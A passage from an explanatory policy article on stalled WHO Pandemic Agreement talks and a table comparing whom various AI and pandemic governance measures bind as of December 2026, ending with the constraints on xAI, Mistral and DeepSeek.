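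Another round of talks ended on 13 November without a final text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* gives the new target as May 2027, a year after the original deadline. *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), from Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement, notes that countries can't sign the agreement until they adopt the annex, and that the United States left WHO in January 2026. The agreement gives WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccination.

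| Measure | Whom it binds in December 2026 | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| US–China AI dialogue | Nobody: the two governments have agreed to talk | All other countries, and every company |
| White House accord | Nobody legally: six American companies made promises | Chinese and European developers |
| EU AI Act | Companies that offer AI in the EU | Models that nobody offers there, and military uses |
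| California's SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | Smaller developers, and models below its computing threshold |
| US chip controls | Chip suppliers and many foreign data centres | Careless developers outside the restricted countries |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | Nobody until enough countries ratify it | The United States, unless it changes course |

The three companies that received an overall F from the Future of Life Institute face different constraints. xAI has signed the accord and is subject to California's law, while Mistral is subject to the EU's. DeepSeek must follow EU rules for what it offers in Europe, and the American chip rule limits its computing power but doesn't require it to be more careful.
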